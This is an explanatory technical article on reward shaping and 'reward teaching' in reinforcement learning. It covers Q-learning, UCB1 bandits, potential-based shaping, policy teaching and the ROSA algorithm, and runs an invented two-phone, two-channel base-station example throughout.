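# Reward shaping by a teacher that does not know the best behaviour in advance

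## Rewards, learners and teachers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. The program takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Reward shaping means changing the rewards to make the program learn faster or end up behaving differently.

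Usually the person who does the shaping already has a good idea of the behaviour they want. Sometimes nobody does. The operator of a mobile network, for instance, may see how the network performs as a whole without knowing in advance which channel is best, and without any way to choose channels on the phones' behalf. Yang, Shi and Shen, in *Teaching Reinforcement Learning Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, gave this situation a general form in 2023. A teacher changes the rewards that a learner receives, cannot act in the task itself, and has to discover what to teach while teaching it. (They call the two parties the principal and the agent. Other researchers write of servers and clients, or leaders and followers.)

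### What the learner does

The usual model of the learner's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. In a maze, the state is the square where the learner stands and the actions are the moves it can make. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

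A move that earns nothing now may lead to a large reward later, so the learner needs to take future rewards into account. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the learner can expect from that state onwards if it follows the policy, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the value. Some models, including that of Yang and colleagues, instead divide the task into episodes of fixed length and add up the rewards without discounting.

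Q-learning is a simple way to find a good policy without knowing the probabilities in advance. The learner keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the discounted reward from taking that action and behaving as well as possible afterwards. When the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [r + γ × (largest entry for s′)]

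The term in brackets is a new estimate, which combines the reward just received with the highest estimated value of any action in the new state. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The learner must keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, rewards must stay within fixed limits, and the learning rates must shrink, though not so quickly that learning stalls. The average reward for a given action in a given state must also not change over time. The proof assumes a table with separate entries, and Watkins had already shown that other representations may fail to converge correctly. The theorem gives no estimate of how long convergence takes.

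### Bandits, regret and UCB1

Much of the theory of teaching concerns a simpler task, the bandit, which is an MDP with a single state. The learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) lists choosing a radio frequency as one application, with a reward of 1 for a successful transmission. A learner that always uses the same frequency never finds out whether another is better. The learner therefore has to divide its time between exploring arms it knows little about and exploiting the arm that looks best so far.

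Take a phone that gets through 80% of the time on channel A and 50% of the time on channel B, and call it phone 1. Its mean rewards are 0.8 and 0.5. Regret is the reward it loses by not knowing from the start that A is better:

regret after T rounds = T × (mean reward of the best arm) − (sum of the mean rewards of the arms it picked)

Each round on B adds 0.3 to the phone's regret. If the phone used only B, its regret would reach 3,000 after 10,000 rounds and keep rising at the same rate. With a good learning rule, regret rises more and more slowly until it barely increases.

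One such rule is UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound", which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced and analysed. The learner tries each arm once. From then on it picks the arm with the highest score, where

score = sample mean + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried that arm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds phone 1 has used A 990 times and B only 10 times, and that its sample means match the true ones. A scores 0.8 + 0.12 = 0.92 and B scores 0.5 + 1.18 = 1.68, so the phone tries B again. As it tries B more often, B's bonus shrinks and A scores higher again. Slivkins explains that an arm can score high because it has given high rewards or because the learner has hardly explored it, and either is a good reason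 to pick it.

UCB1 picks a worse arm only when at least one of three conditions holds: the best arm's sample mean is below its true mean by more than the bonus, the worse arm's sample mean is above its true mean by more than the bonus, or the worse arm's bonus is still more than half the gap Δ between the two true means. Auer and colleagues show that the first two are so rare that they account for only a handful of picks over all rounds. The third becomes impossible after about 8 ln T / Δ² tries of the worse arm. For phone 1, with a gap of 0.3, the full bound is about 823 expected tries of B in the first 10,000 rounds and about 1,028 in the first 100,000. Because regret is logarithmic, ten times as many rounds add only about 200 tries to the bound.

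No rule can do much better than this. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, under mild assumptions, regret must grow at least logarithmically. A competent learner therefore never quite stops testing the arm that looks worse, and a teacher has to allow for this continued testing.

### How the teacher intervenes

The teacher's only tool is the reward on its way to the learner. Each round has four steps:

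1. The learner picks an action, based on the rewards it has seen so far.
2. The environment produces the task reward, which is what the learner would receive if no teacher intervened. The teacher observes the action and the reward.
3. The teacher chooses an adjustment, which may be positive, negative or zero.
4. The learner receives the sum of the task reward and the adjustment, and adds it to its history.

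*Reward Teaching for Federated Multi-armed Bandits* (Shi, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses this protocol with many learners at once, each facing its own bandit. Yang and colleagues use it with one learner at a time in an MDP.

The teacher adjusts the reward after seeing the learner's action, so it can raise the reward for one action and lower it for another. The learner sees only the total and cannot tell which part came from the environment. In the model of Shi and colleagues, the total must also stay between 0 and 1, the natural range of the rewards, so the teacher can add at most 0.2 to a reward of 0.8 but can take away all of it. They assume that the learner cannot detect adjustments that keep the total within this range. They also assume that the learner does not act strategically against the teacher. This is reasonable for a phone running a built-in protocol, but less obviously so for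 other learners they consider, such as sellers on a shopping platform that adjusts their bonuses.

Adjustments also persist, because UCB1 averages over all the rewards the learner has received. An adjustment from round 5 still has some weight in round 5,000. If the teacher changes which action it encourages, its new adjustments have to outweigh the earlier ones.

Shi and colleagues argue for influencing phones indirectly rather than reprogramming them. A network has a great many devices, and updating them all often means changing hardware as well as software. Base stations already measure signal quality and send feedback to phones, and adjusting that feedback, or the bandwidth behind it, requires no change to the phones.

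### Two phones and two channels

A small version of their base-station example, with invented numbers, is enough to compare most teaching methods. The teacher is a base station and the learners are two phones, each running UCB1 on its own rewards.

| Mean reward | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Phone 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Phone 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The base station wants a single channel on which to broadcast to everyone, so it judges a channel by its average over the phones. By that standard B is best, even though phone 1 does better on A. (If each phone could simply keep its favourite, the average would be 0.85 and there would be nothing to teach. The conflict exists because the broadcast needs one channel.)

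Without a teacher, phone 2 settles on B and phone 1 settles on A. Each time a phone picks A, the base station loses 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. The UCB1 bound implies that phone 1 picks A in at least about 9,100 of the first 10,000 rounds in expectation. The base station's expected regret is then at least about 2,300, and it keeps growing in proportion to time. Judged by its own rewards, phone 1 is learning very well. Regret therefore depends on whose goal is used to measure it, and in teaching problems this is normally the teacher's.

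### Speeding up and redirecting

Most work on helping reinforcement learners has a different purpose from the base station's. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods in which a person or another program watches the learner and assists it with demonstrations, advice or extra rewards. They describe the objective as helping the learner reach its own goal faster. One of their examples is a simulated bicycle that would otherwise receive a reward only at the end of its ride. The designers added rewards for cycling towards the goal, and the learner found the solution sooner.

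When the teacher only wants to speed up learning, it and the learner agree about what counts as success, and the danger is that the extra rewards accidentally change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping prevents this by using a bonus equal to the discounted change in some function of the state. The base station, however, must change which channel is best for phone 1, or at least which one appears best to it. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction, using "reward shaping" for adjustments that keep the best policy and "reward teaching" for adjustments that lead to another one. A teacher that only speeds up learning can also stop adding rewards once the learner has found the best policy, whereas one that redirects the learner is working against the task reward, which continues to favour channel A for as long as phone 1 keeps testing it.

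### Known and unknown targets

The target policy is the behaviour that the teacher wants the learner to adopt. If the base station knew from the start that B was the target, it would only have to decide how to make A unattractive to phone 1. An attacker who corrupts a learner's rewards to push it towards a chosen action faces the same mathematical problem, and much of the early theory comes from research on such attacks. Yang and colleagues note that the attack designs they build on assume a target policy fixed in advance.

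If the base station does not know the target in advance, it needs data on both channels from both phones. It cannot try a channel itself, so it depends on the choices of the phones, which explore to increase their own rewards. Channel A's rewards are so low for phone 2 that UCB1 tries it at most about 119 times in expectation over 10,000 rounds. The base station therefore learns slowly how bad A is for phone 2. It could inflate A's rewards to get more data, but the inflated rewards would stay in phone 2's history, and the base station would have to undo their effect if B turned out to be the target. The problem is hard because what the base station does to find the target can make the target harder to teach.

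Settings also differ in what the teacher can observe. In Shi and colleagues' setting, the teacher sees each learner's reward and has to estimate the overall average from those rewards. Yang and colleagues let the teacher see a separate system-level reward after every action. They treat the learner as part of the teacher's environment, so choosing adjustments becomes its own MDP, called the teaching MDP.

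### Speed, cost and guarantees

Learning speed, teaching cost and convergence guarantees allow comparison between methods that otherwise have little in common. Learning speed is how quickly the learner comes to behave as the teacher wants, usually measured by regret with respect to the teacher's goal. Teaching cost is a measure of how much the teacher adjusts the rewards. Shi and colleagues add up the absolute sizes of the adjustments, so cutting a reward from 1 to 0.4 adds 0.6 to the total, as does raising it from 0.4 to 1. A convergence guarantee is a proof that the learner, the teacher or both approach a stated optimum under stated assumptions.

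The teacher has to trade off speed against the total size of its reward adjustments. A base station that never adjusts rewards loses 0.25 every time phone 1 uses A. One that rewrites every reward has as much control as the protocol allows, but its adjustments may keep adding up for as long as the network runs. Shi and colleagues track the total loss and the total adjustment separately and try to keep both low. Yang and colleagues combine them into one score per step, the system-level reward minus α times the size of the adjustment, where α is the penalty per unit of adjustment. This gives the teacher a single number to maximise, but the optimal behaviour then depends on α.

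A teacher that is still working out its target will want to change its adjustments as it learns, but doing so breaks an assumption behind the learner's guarantee. The theorem on UCB1 allows some dependence between successive rewards, but it requires each arm's expected reward to stay the same whatever has happened before. Q-learning's theorem has a similar requirement. If the adjustments eventually settle into a fixed function of state and action, Q-learning's guarantee applies again, because its theorem holds from any starting table. The standard bound for UCB1 does not carry over so easily, because the old rewards remain in the algorithm's averages. Waiting for the adjustments to settle also takes time, and Q-learning's guarantee requires endless exploration, which means more rounds in which the teacher must either accept a poor action or adjust the reward to discourage it.

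## 1999 to 2022: fixed bonuses and teachers that know the target

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) trained a learner to both keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. Extra rewards for riding towards the goal sped up learning, but the task is also the best-known example of reward shaping going wrong. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) recounts that one reasonable-looking bonus for progress led the learner to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus repeatedly, instead of going to the goal.

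The learning algorithm worked correctly. Suppose the learner gets a bonus of 1 for every step that brings the bicycle closer to the goal and 0 for every step away from it. Half of each circle brings the bicycle closer, so the learner collects bonuses on every lap and returns to where it started, where it can repeat the lap. Reaching the goal would end the bonuses. If the bonuses are large enough, circling is the best policy under the rewards the learner receives.

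### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell published a form of bonus that prevents this. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, the adjustment is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's discount factor. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, likens the potential to a landscape laid over the states. Moving uphill usually earns a bonus, and moving back down costs the learner something.

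Suppose a place far from the goal has potential 0, a place near it has potential 10, and γ is 0.9. Riding from the far place to the near one earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Riding back loses 10, but that happens one step later, so discounting reduces the loss to 9 and the round trip earns nothing overall.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Add up the adjustments along the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

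[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) at the start cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the next bracket, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T steps, the sum is γᵀ times the potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. If the potentials stay within fixed limits, the γᵀ term shrinks to zero as T grows, and the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the policies keep their order and the best ones remain the best. In the Q-table, the correct entry for every action in state s falls by Φ(s), which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

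When a task ends after a finite number of steps, the last term does not vanish. If a maze has two exits with potentials 0 and 10, the learner gets a leftover bonus for choosing the second exit. Designers usually fix this by giving every final state a potential of zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credits Grześ with showing in 2017 that a learner can converge to a different solution if they don't.

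Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the task's transitions or rewards, no other kind of bonus on transitions is certain to preserve the best policies, apart from simple rescaling of the reward. Other bonuses can still preserve them in particular tasks.

The guarantee makes potential-based shaping useless to the base station. A bandit has only one state, so s′ always equals s. The adjustment is therefore (γ − 1)Φ whichever channel phone 1 picks, and the phone would still prefer channel A.

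### Why a safe bonus may not speed up learning

The 1999 theorem concerns which policies are best, not how quickly a learner finds them. Laud and DeJong (2003) pointed out in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had shown faster learning only by experiment, and had largely not analysed which bonuses speed up learning and which delay it.

Laud and DeJong's own answer relies on the "reward horizon", roughly the number of decisions a learner must make before it gets accurate feedback. The horizon is one if a single step's reward is enough to show which action is best, and as long as the task if all the information arrives at the end. They built a simple algorithm that tries every policy within the horizon. With two actions and no randomness, there are 1,024 such policies for a horizon of ten and eight for a horizon of three. They proved that the experience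 the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. On this account, shaping helps when it shortens the horizon. The proof covers this algorithm, and for ordinary Q-learning they offered only a brief experiment.

The ideal potential for a state is its true value under the best policy. The task reward plus the adjustment then averages zero for a best action and less than zero for any other, so the learner needs to look only one step ahead. But a designer who knew those values would already know the best behaviour. A teacher that doesn't know it has to guess the values, and a guess may lengthen the search.

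Wiewiora showed exactly what such a guess does to a Q-learner. Take one learner that receives potential-based adjustments and another that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry of its table for state s. Give both the same experience, an action a in state s that earns r and leads to s′. The size of each update depends on the gap between the new estimate and the old entry. If Q is the first learner's table, the gaps are

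- with adjustments: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × (largest Q for s′) − Q(s, a)
- with a head start: r + γ × (largest Q for s′ + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

These are equal, so the two tables change by the same amount at every step and always differ by Φ(s). The two learners also behave alike under most rules for choosing actions, because those rules depend only on the differences between a state's entries.

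Potential-based shaping thus sets the starting values in a table that the teacher cannot access. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal to reach, a learner whose entries start too low may need exponential time to find the goal even once. If the entries start too high and the task has no randomness, the learner finds the goal in polynomial time. This is because the learner is drawn to untried actions only when their entries are high.

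Müller and Kudenko (2025) then showed that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial Q-values and the task rewards. They increased this benefit by adding a constant c to every potential, which preserved the preferences the potential function encoded. The shift changes each adjustment by (γ − 1)c, the same amount for every action, so in theory it should make no difference once the learner has finished learning. During learning, however, it determines whether actions the learner has tried look better or worse than those it has not. Bahrpeyma notes that the shift measurably improved results with neural networks.

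### Potentials that change during learning

A teacher that is still finding out what to encourage will want to revise its potential. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that it can do so safely if it keeps careful track of time. The adjustment for a move has to use the old state's potential as it was when the learner left, and the new state's potential as it is when the learner arrives:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

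The arrival value at one step is then the departure value at the next, so the terms cancel as before and only the starting potential remains. Bahrpeyma lists the conditions, which include bounded potentials and a fixed potential, usually zero, at the end of each episode.

A teacher that responds to its learner may use a potential that depends on something inside the learner, such as its current value estimates. The cancellation then holds only for a larger problem whose states include those internals. Bahrpeyma warns that this does not imply the best policies of the original task remain the best. Many modern learners also store past experience and reuse it. If a program updates the arrival potential of a stored step but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel.

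Behboudian and colleagues found an error in a 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues, which used changing potentials to turn any advice into potential-based form. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed this because people find it easier to say "moving right is good" than to assign a potential to every state. Their method learns a second table, Φ(s, a), using the negative of the advice as its reward. Once this table settles, its discounted change from one step to the next equals the original advice, so the learner receives roughly what the adviser intended. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if the table started at zero, the shaping would not change which policy is best.

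In fact the learner's values are off by the current entry Φₜ(s, a), not the initial one. Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, the error differs between actions and can change which action has the highest value. The original experiments used only good advice and did not reveal the problem. Behboudian and colleagues tried bad advice on a two-by-two grid, rewarding the learner with 1 for moves away from the goal. Under the published method, the learner never settled on the shortest route, even when they raised the initial rate of random exploration from 10% to 50%.

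They then corrected the method by adding the current potential back whenever the learner chose an action. The corrected learner found the best route despite bad advice, but with good advice it learned more slowly than a learner with no advice. Steady positive advice keeps pushing the potential further below zero. The correction uses the latest value, which is more negative than the values used to calculate the earlier bonuses, so it penalises the actions that the adviser recommended.

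Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. It adds the advice to the learner's scores when the learner chooses an action, with a weight that falls to zero over a set number of episodes. On the small grid, PIES reached the best policy with bad advice and learned faster with good advice. Good advice also sped up learning on a larger grid and a pole-balancing task. On the small grid, they phased out the bad advice over 5 episodes and the good advice over 50, so the results depend on someone knowing how good the advice is. PIES also needs access to how the learner picks actions, which a teacher limited to rewards does not have.

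### Teaching a chosen policy

Policy teaching redirects a learner to a particular policy that it would not otherwise adopt. Zhang and Parkes studied how a party can use incentives to do this in 2008, and extended the work with Chen in 2009. They also placed it within environment design, a broader framework in which an interested party makes limited changes to an agent's surroundings to influence what it does.

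Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010), in *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, give an example in which the reward changes that Zhang and colleagues allowed cannot produce the desired behaviour. Their teacher leaves the rewards alone and changes how the environment responds to actions. They compare this teacher to a parent who puts stabilisers on a child's bicycle and gradually raises them. Promising sweets would make the child try harder but would not make balancing easier.

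Such a teacher could achieve almost anything by rebuilding the environment, so Rabinovich and colleagues penalise it for its changes. At each stage they compare two random processes: the learner's current policy in the modified environment, and the target policy in the original one. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence rate, a standard measure of the difference between the two, which is zero when they match. It covers both the learner's departures from the target policy and any changes to the environment that are still in place. In their experiments the method sped up ordinary learning and solved some teaching tasks that were hard or impossible for other methods. The teacher had to know the target policy, the learner's algorithm and the learner's starting condition.

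In 2022 Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, returned to changing rewards but relaxed the target. Their teacher rules out certain actions in certain states, perhaps for safety, and accepts any policy that avoids them. It looks for a new reward function that satisfies one condition: every policy that is optimal or nearly optimal under the new rewards must be admissible. Among the reward functions that qualify, it minimises

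(distance between the new and original rewards) − λ × (learner's performance under the original rewards)

The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and λ sets how much weight the teacher gives to performance. If several policies are nearly optimal, the teacher plans for the one that performs worst.

Accepting any of several policies makes the computation harder than insisting on one. For a single target policy, earlier researchers had found tractable ways to compute the lowest-cost change under certain assumptions about the task. A set of admissible policies can contain exponentially many members, and the teacher has to work out which one it can encourage at the lowest cost. Banihashem and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard even to approximate, including when λ is zero. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always keep the cost within a factor of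 √((SA)¹⁻ᵖ) of the minimum, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and p any constant between 0 and 1. With p close to 0, the factor is almost √(SA), which is about 32 for 100 states and 10 actions. This is a worst-case result, and they also built a local search algorithm that was useful in simulations.

The difficulty disappears when actions do not affect the next state, as in a bandit. Banihashem and colleagues give an exact solution: choose the admissible action with the highest original reward, raise its reward, and cut any competing reward that is above a certain threshold. If B is phone 1's only admissible channel, the solution lowers A's mean from 0.8 to just under the midpoint of 0.65 and raises B's from 0.5 to just over it. The learner in their model receives the new rewards in advance and computes a policy from them, so the change counts only once. A phone that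 learns by trial and error receives an adjustment at every step, so keeping the total adjustment small calls for a very different solution.

### Treating the learner's table as part of the state

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, wrote down the problem of teaching a Q-learner step by step. The environment has no rewards of its own, so everything the learner receives comes from the teacher. They describe it as a teaching MDP:

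- The state consists of the learner's current state, the action it has just taken, the state it is about to enter, and its whole Q-table.
- The teacher's action is a reward, which can be any real number.
- Each step costs 1 until the learner's table favours the target policy.
- After each reward, the learner updates its table and picks its next action, and the environment determines where that action leads.

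The teacher looks for a rule that reaches the target in the fewest steps on average. This is an ordinary decision problem, so the teacher can solve it with reinforcement learning too. Chuang and colleagues used a standard deep learning method called TD3.

They illustrate it with a dog on a row of four tiles with its home at the right-hand end. The dog starts on the tile next to home, and the teacher wants it to learn to walk right from every tile. Rewarding it for going home would keep it on the last tile, where it would learn nothing about the other three. The best teacher therefore first encourages the wrong behaviour, getting the dog to walk all the way left, and then teaches it to go right at each tile on the way back. This takes 11 steps on average.

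The average is the same for any learning rate and discount factor that allow Q-learning to converge. Chuang and colleagues proved more generally that an optimal teacher needs the same expected number of steps for any two learners in the family they studied, if the learners' initial tables rank the actions in the same order. The teacher can choose a reward large enough to compensate for a slow learning rate, but only because it knows the learner's update rule and sees the table. The 791 people they recruited to teach such dogs did not know the rule. They taught fairly efficiently when the learner had a high learning rate and gave little weight to future rewards, but still fell short of the optimum.

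A teacher in this formulation must know the target in advance, and its objective penalizes time but not the size of its rewards.

### How many steps a teacher needs

Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2021), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, asked how the number of steps teaching takes depends on the teacher's powers. They define the teaching dimension as the expected number of steps that the best possible teacher needs for the least favourable task, target policy and initial table. All their teachers see the learner's table, know its update rule and can set any reward, but they differ in what else they control.

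| Level | What the teacher chooses | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward, states and the learner's action | S |
| 2 | Reward and states | S(A − 1) |
| 3 | Reward, and states among those the environment allows | of order SAH × (1/(1 − ε))ᴰ |
| 4 | Reward only | of order SAH × (1/((1 − ε)p))ᴰ |

Here H is the length of an episode and ε is the probability that the learner explores instead of taking the action it currently ranks highest. D is the number of moves needed to reach the most remote state, and p is the smallest non-zero probability of any transition.

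The level-1 teacher can place the learner in each state, make it perform the target action and give a reward large enough to give that action the state's highest value in the table, so one step per state is enough.

At level 2 the learner chooses its own actions. In the worst case the target action is ranked last, and a learner that never explores tries the other A − 1 actions first, so the teacher has to punish each of them in turn. A learner that explores may find the target action early, but it may also waste a step on an action the teacher has already punished. Zhang and colleagues show that these effects cancel out in the worst case, so the expected number of visits is A − 1 for any rate of exploration.

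Getting the learner to the right place is the main difficulty at level 3. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a task they call the peacock, in which a long chain of states (the neck) leads to a fan of states (the tail). Any wrong move in the neck sends the learner to a dead end until the episode ends. The teacher can make the learner prefer the right move everywhere, but the learner still explores with probability ε at each step, so it gets through a neck of D steps without exploring only (1 − ε)ᴰ of the time. It has to get through the neck again for every lesson in the tail. If ε is 0.1 and the neck has ten steps, this multiplies the teaching time by about 2.9.

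A level-4 teacher must also wait for the environment to produce the transition it needs. If each correct move in the neck works only half the time, the factor rises from 2.9 to about 2,900. Yet in the problems considered here, the teacher normally controls only rewards. Even if it knows the target and can read the learner's table, the number of steps it needs may grow exponentially with the distance to remote states. Exploration, which a Q-learner needs to find a good policy on its own, slows teaching in this example.

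### The price of a known arm

A phone choosing between two channels has no remote states. If its learning rule were in the family that Zhang and colleagues studied, and the teacher could set any reward, one step would be enough on average. But the base station has to keep rewards between 0 and 1, and UCB1 never stops testing the channel that looks worse. How much the base station has to intervene then depends on which rewards it changes.

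A teacher that knows from the start that B is the target can leave B's rewards alone and lower A's. It changes a reward only when the phone picks A, and the worse A looks, the less often that happens. The mathematics comes from research on reward poisoning, which studies attacks that corrupt rewards.

The UCB1 bound of Auer and colleagues limits the expected number of picks of the worse arm over T rounds to 8 ln T / Δ² + 4.3, where Δ is now the gap between the mean rewards that the learner experiences. If the base station cuts every reward from A to 0, phone 1 experiences means of 0 and 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds, it picks A at most about 299 times in expectation. The base station cuts the reward by 0.8 on average each time, so the expected total cut is at most about 240.

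Suppose instead that the base station raises every reward from B to 1. Phone 1 then chooses between 0.8 from A and 1 from B, and with this gap of 0.2 it picks A at most about 1,846 times. It picks B in the remaining rounds, of which there are at least about 8,150. The base station has to add 0.5 each time the method succeeds in getting phone 1 to pick B, so it adds at least about 4,080 in total.

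| Rule for phone 1, over 10,000 rounds | Means phone 1 sees (A, B) | Expected picks of A | Expected total adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut every A reward to 0 | 0, 0.5 | at most 299 | at most 240 |
| Cancel half of A's successes | 0.4, 0.5 | at most 7,370 | at most 2,950 |
| Raise every B reward to 1 | 0.8, 1 | at most 1,846 | at least 4,080 |

A smaller cut gives a worse bound on the total cost. Cancelling half of A's successes halves the cost of each pick, but it leaves a gap of only 0.1, which raises the bound on the number of picks by a factor of about 25. The midpoint solution of Banihashem and colleagues would also have a high cost here. It changes both channels by at least 0.15, so the total would be at least 1,500 if the base station incurred a cost at every step.

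The difference grows with the number of rounds. When T rises from 10,000 to 100,000, the bound for cutting A to 0 rises only from 240 to about 300, because the number of picks grows with the logarithm of T. Raising B to 1 would take at least 48,800 over 100,000 rounds. Cutting A also reduces the base station's expected regret from phone 1 to at most 75 over 10,000 rounds. Without teaching, it would be at least about 2,300.

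To follow this rule, the base station must know that B is the target, but it does not need to know either channel's mean. If it guessed the target wrong, it would fill phone 1's history with zeros for the channel it later wanted to encourage, and learn nothing about which channel is better for the network. Shi and colleagues later bounded the cost for a teacher that has to find the best channel first.

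### Teachers that are partly wrong

A teacher may also have a target that is mostly right. Reid (2020) tested this in *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation*, using a grid game where a hunter chases randomly moving prey. The hunter receives −1 for every step until it catches the prey. Reid first trained one Q-learner for 20,000 episodes and then used its table as the teacher for a new one.

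In one version, the teacher subtracted 10 whenever the new learner took an action other than the best one in the teacher's table. The learner improved much faster at first but levelled off after a couple of thousand episodes and ended up worse than a learner trained with plain Q-learning. Reid thinks the likely reason is that the teacher kept punishing small departures from its own policy, some of which may have been improvements. This is plausible because one penalty is as bad as ten extra steps of the chase, so the learner will take a long detour to avoid it.

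Punishing only the worst of the four possible actions gave a smaller boost at the start but did less harm later, and the new learner outperformed its teacher throughout. A flawed table presumably identifies the worst action more reliably than the best one. Reid also tried penalising each action in proportion to how much worse it looked than the best one, but this required feedback at every step. Reid judged punishing only the worst action the most useful.

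When the teacher added praise, rewarding the action it considered best as well as punishing the worst, learning slowed severely and may not have converged at all. Reid guesses that the learner ignored the prey and returned to places where it had earned praise, much like the bicycle going round in circles. If the teacher's values had served as a potential instead, mistakes in them could have slowed the learner but not changed which policy was best.

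These results come from one small game with rules that Reid wrote by hand. Reid proposed replacing those rules with a teacher that learns how to guide other learners and whose own objective includes a penalty for the feedback it gives.

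## 2021 to 2024: teachers that learn from the learner's progress

Reid's teachers could only pass on what was already in their tables. A teacher that knows nothing about the task can instead learn from the learner, by trying an adjustment, seeing whether the learner then does better, and repeating what helps. The teacher and learner share one goal, so they have no conflict like the one between the base station and phone 1, but neither knows the solution at the start.

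### Two learners that change at once

When the teacher learns too, the teacher and the learner each face a problem that keeps changing. Suppose a teacher adds a bonus for reaching a doorway in a maze. While the learner moves at random, the bonus makes it visit the doorway more often. Once the learner goes through the doorway every time, the bonus has no further effect, so the teacher's early data are a poor guide to later episodes. Likewise, the learner's reward at the doorway changes whenever the teacher revises the bonus.

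Q-learning's convergence proof does not cover rewards that keep changing, and two programs that learn at the same time may keep adapting to each other without either settling. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem on changing potentials does not remove this difficulty because, as Bahrpeyma points out, it concerns which policies are best, not what happens when a neural network has to fit its value estimates to changing rewards.

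### ROSA: a teacher that pays to intervene

*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023) describes teaching as a game between a "shaper" (the teacher) and a "controller" (the learner). Its algorithm is called ROSA, short for Reinforcement Learning Optimising Shaping Algorithm. Both see the current state, but only the learner's actions affect what happens next in the task.

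In each state the teacher first decides whether to switch its adjustments on. If it does, they stay on for a random number of steps, with a fixed probability of switching off at each one. While they are on, the teacher also chooses a number for each state the learner visits. The adjustment for a move is

γ × (number for the new state) − (number for the old state)

This is the potential-based form from 1999, except that a program chooses the potential while it is still learning. The theory also requires the potential to be zero whenever the adjustments switch on or off. Suppose they are on for three moves, γ is 0.9, and the teacher's potentials for the four states are 0, 2, 5 and 0. The learner receives adjustments of 1.8, 2.5 and −5, which add up to 1.8 + 2.25 − 4.05 = 0 after discounting.

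The total is zero for every such stretch, regardless of what the learner does or which numbers the teacher picks in between, so the same policies remain best.

The teacher has its own score, which at each step is

(task reward + adjustment) − (charge, if the teacher has just switched on) + (novelty bonus)

The teacher receives a fixed penalty each time it starts to intervene, regardless of how large its adjustments are or how long they last. The penalty therefore limits how often the teacher starts to intervene, but not how much it changes the rewards. It is meant to make the teacher selective. In most states, the teacher then only has to learn whether to intervene, which is easier than the learner's problem, so it can learn fast enough to be useful.

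The novelty bonus is high when the learner reaches a state it has rarely visited, and fades with repeated visits. Many earlier methods give such a bonus to the learner, which may then keep exploring instead of doing the task. In ROSA, only the teacher receives it. This encourages the teacher to guide the learner to new states without changing the learner's own goal.

### What the ROSA proofs cover

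Mguni and colleagues prove that the game has a stable point, where neither party could do better by changing its policy alone. They also prove that ROSA converges to this point and that the learner's policy there is optimal for the original task. They deal with the moving problem by showing that the game is equivalent to one in which both parties maximise the same objective, which can be solved as a single MDP. The proof assumes, among other things, that the teacher intervenes only a finite number of times and that the novelty bonus eventually fades.

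The convergence result also covers learners that estimate values as a weighted sum of fixed features. Their final error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error those features allow, a factor of about 2.3 for γ = 0.9 and 7.1 for γ = 0.99. But in the experiments, the teacher and the learner both used neural networks, which this result does not cover.

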